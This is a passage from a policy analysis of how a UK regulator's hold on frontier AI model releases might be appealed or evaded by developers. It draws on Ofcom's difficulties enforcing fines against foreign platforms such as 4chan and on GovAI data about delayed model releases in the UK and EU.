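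A developer might sue over a decision with less at stake to stop it becoming a precedent, or might choose not to sue because it wants a good relationship with the regulator. But litigation need not end that relationship. Cheshire told MPs that Meta was engaging with Ofcom "despite suing us three times".

The developer could also ask the regulator to withdraw the hold in return for a binding promise to delay its release, add a safeguard or sell only to vetted customers. How much it offers should depend on what it could expect from going to court. The next table assumes that the developer loses £60 million over 90 days, spends £3 million on the case and can launch the day after it wins.

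| If the developer sues | Expected cost of suing | Longest voluntary delay worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hold stays in force, with no ruling until it ends | £63 million | The full 90 days |
| The court rules on 27 March, with a 40% chance of a win | £46.2 million | 69 days |
| The court rules on 27 March, with a 60% chance of a win | £37.8 million | 56 days |
| The court suspends the hold until after 29 May | £3 million | Four days |

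In the second row, for example, the developer has lost £18 million by the end of 27 March. It has a 40% chance of stopping its losses there and a 60% chance of losing the full £60 million, so its expected loss is £43.2 million before legal costs.

If a merits appeal raised the developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the developer would insist on a delay 13 days shorter. If the hold were suspended, the developer would insist on a delay 65 days shorter. The rule on suspension could therefore matter far more than the standard of review in negotiations over a hold.

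A company with little hope of a timely ruling may agree to too much. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority merger outcome statistics* says that companies have felt pressured to offer concessions early in merger investigations, even when they firmly believed the CMA's case was weak. Steptoe is a law firm, not a neutral observer, but the table shows why a company might do this. Steptoe also sees this pressure as part of the background to the government's decision to replace the CMA's chair in early 2025. Companies that think they cannot win in court may lobby ministers instead, which could make a regulator just as cautious as a strict tribunal would.

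### Companies that ignore the regulator

The appeal route makes little difference to a company that neither appeals nor obeys. Ofcom's head of online safety told peers in a letter on 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, discussed the unpaid fines with MPs on 20 October. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid two of eleven fines, but Griffiths's letter shows that eleven was the number of providers, not fines. The report also said that four of the non-paying sites had blocked UK users and three had changed nothing.

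A provider can change its behaviour even when it has not paid a fine. On 4 September Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and that the provider had introduced age checks. The case does not show whether the provider acted because of the investigation, the fine or the threat of a block.

Griffiths said that Ofcom can collect a fine fairly simply from a company with UK assets, by getting a court judgment and sending bailiffs. If the company has no UK assets, Ofcom has to find its assets and the people behind it, then persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Most of the services Ofcom has fined are small and based abroad. Ofcom expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and to have UK assets it could pursue if they did not.

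#### What the US court said about 4chan

4chan has tested these limits. Ofcom followed its £20,000 fine with daily penalties that totalled £6,000, and in March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages. By then, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' case against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that he found Ofcom immune because US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but he thought Ofcom was acting as a regulator rather than a business. He said they were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The forums could still challenge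 the decisions in Britain, or defend themselves in America if Ofcom tried to collect its fines there.

Judge Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom had infringed the forums' right to free speech or whether it could enforce the fines, but his opinion contained some encouragement for 4chan. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes Contreras as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They also do not have to enforce foreign penalties, even when these raise no constitutional problem.

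Ofcom has not yet tried to enforce a fine in an American court, so Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, goes too far in treating these remarks as the practical end of the dispute. But Dawes conceded on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money.

A merits appeal in Britain would not remove these obstacles, because they concern the US Constitution and the punitive nature of the fine, but it might make a company more willing to argue its case in Britain first. An AI developer could try similar arguments in US courts, which have sometimes treated source code as protected speech. It is far from clear whether the same protection covers a model's weights.

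Open defiance seems to be rare. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. Others may have quietly ignored Ofcom or blocked British users. That could change, because Congress is considering two bills that, according to Byrne, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. If either became law, an American developer might be able to challenge a British hold in a US court.

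#### Which developers could afford to ignore a hold?

Most well-known American frontier developers have offices, staff and paying customers in the UK, so they have much more to lose than 4chan and could not easily ignore a fine or a hold.

| Developer | An unpaid fine | A hold | How much the appeal route matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has UK offices, customers and assets | The regulator can seize assets | The developer would probably obey while it sued | A great deal |
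| Sells access from abroad and has no UK assets | The regulator may need a foreign court | The developer could block UK users, or risk a court blocking it | Somewhat, if it values its UK customers |
| Publishes weights from abroad and has no UK business | The regulator may never collect | Other people can still share the weights | Very little |

Ofcom wants more help with companies that have no UK assets. It cannot currently ask a court to block a service just because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths proposed allowing court orders in that case, and also against a service that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. He also suggested letting Ofcom demand interim action itself in urgent cases, because going to court is slow. An AI regulator with similar powers could put real pressure on a foreign company that sold access to its model.

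### Would developers withhold models from the UK?

A developer can also obey a hold indefinitely by leaving the UK market, or avoid the regulator by never launching there. Elle Smith thinks this would be especially damaging because Britain depends on American and Chinese models.

The best evidence on delayed releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Measured against US release dates, 7% were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

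The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found to regulation, mostly data protection law and particularly the use of personal data in training. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Meta had the highest rates of delay or non-release, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

These delays rarely affected access to the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest at the time, although European software developers could use the model as soon as Americans could. GovAI found no delays in either market for models released publicly in the first five months of 2026, but companies limited some models to selected users.

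The UK and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws throughout the period. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. If that is right, clear rules about which models need testing might keep more releases on schedule than a wider right of appeal would.

But the study cannot show how appeal rights affect releases. The companies delayed their own models, and no UK regulator could impose a hold. UK data protection law already let companies challenge the Information Commissioner's factual findings before the First-tier Tribunal, so the right to a fairly full appeal did not prevent the delays. Nobody knows whether companies would have delayed more models if they could have sought only judicial review. The data also leave out Chinese developers, which publish many of the leading open-weight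 models and may have less reason to worry about a British fine.
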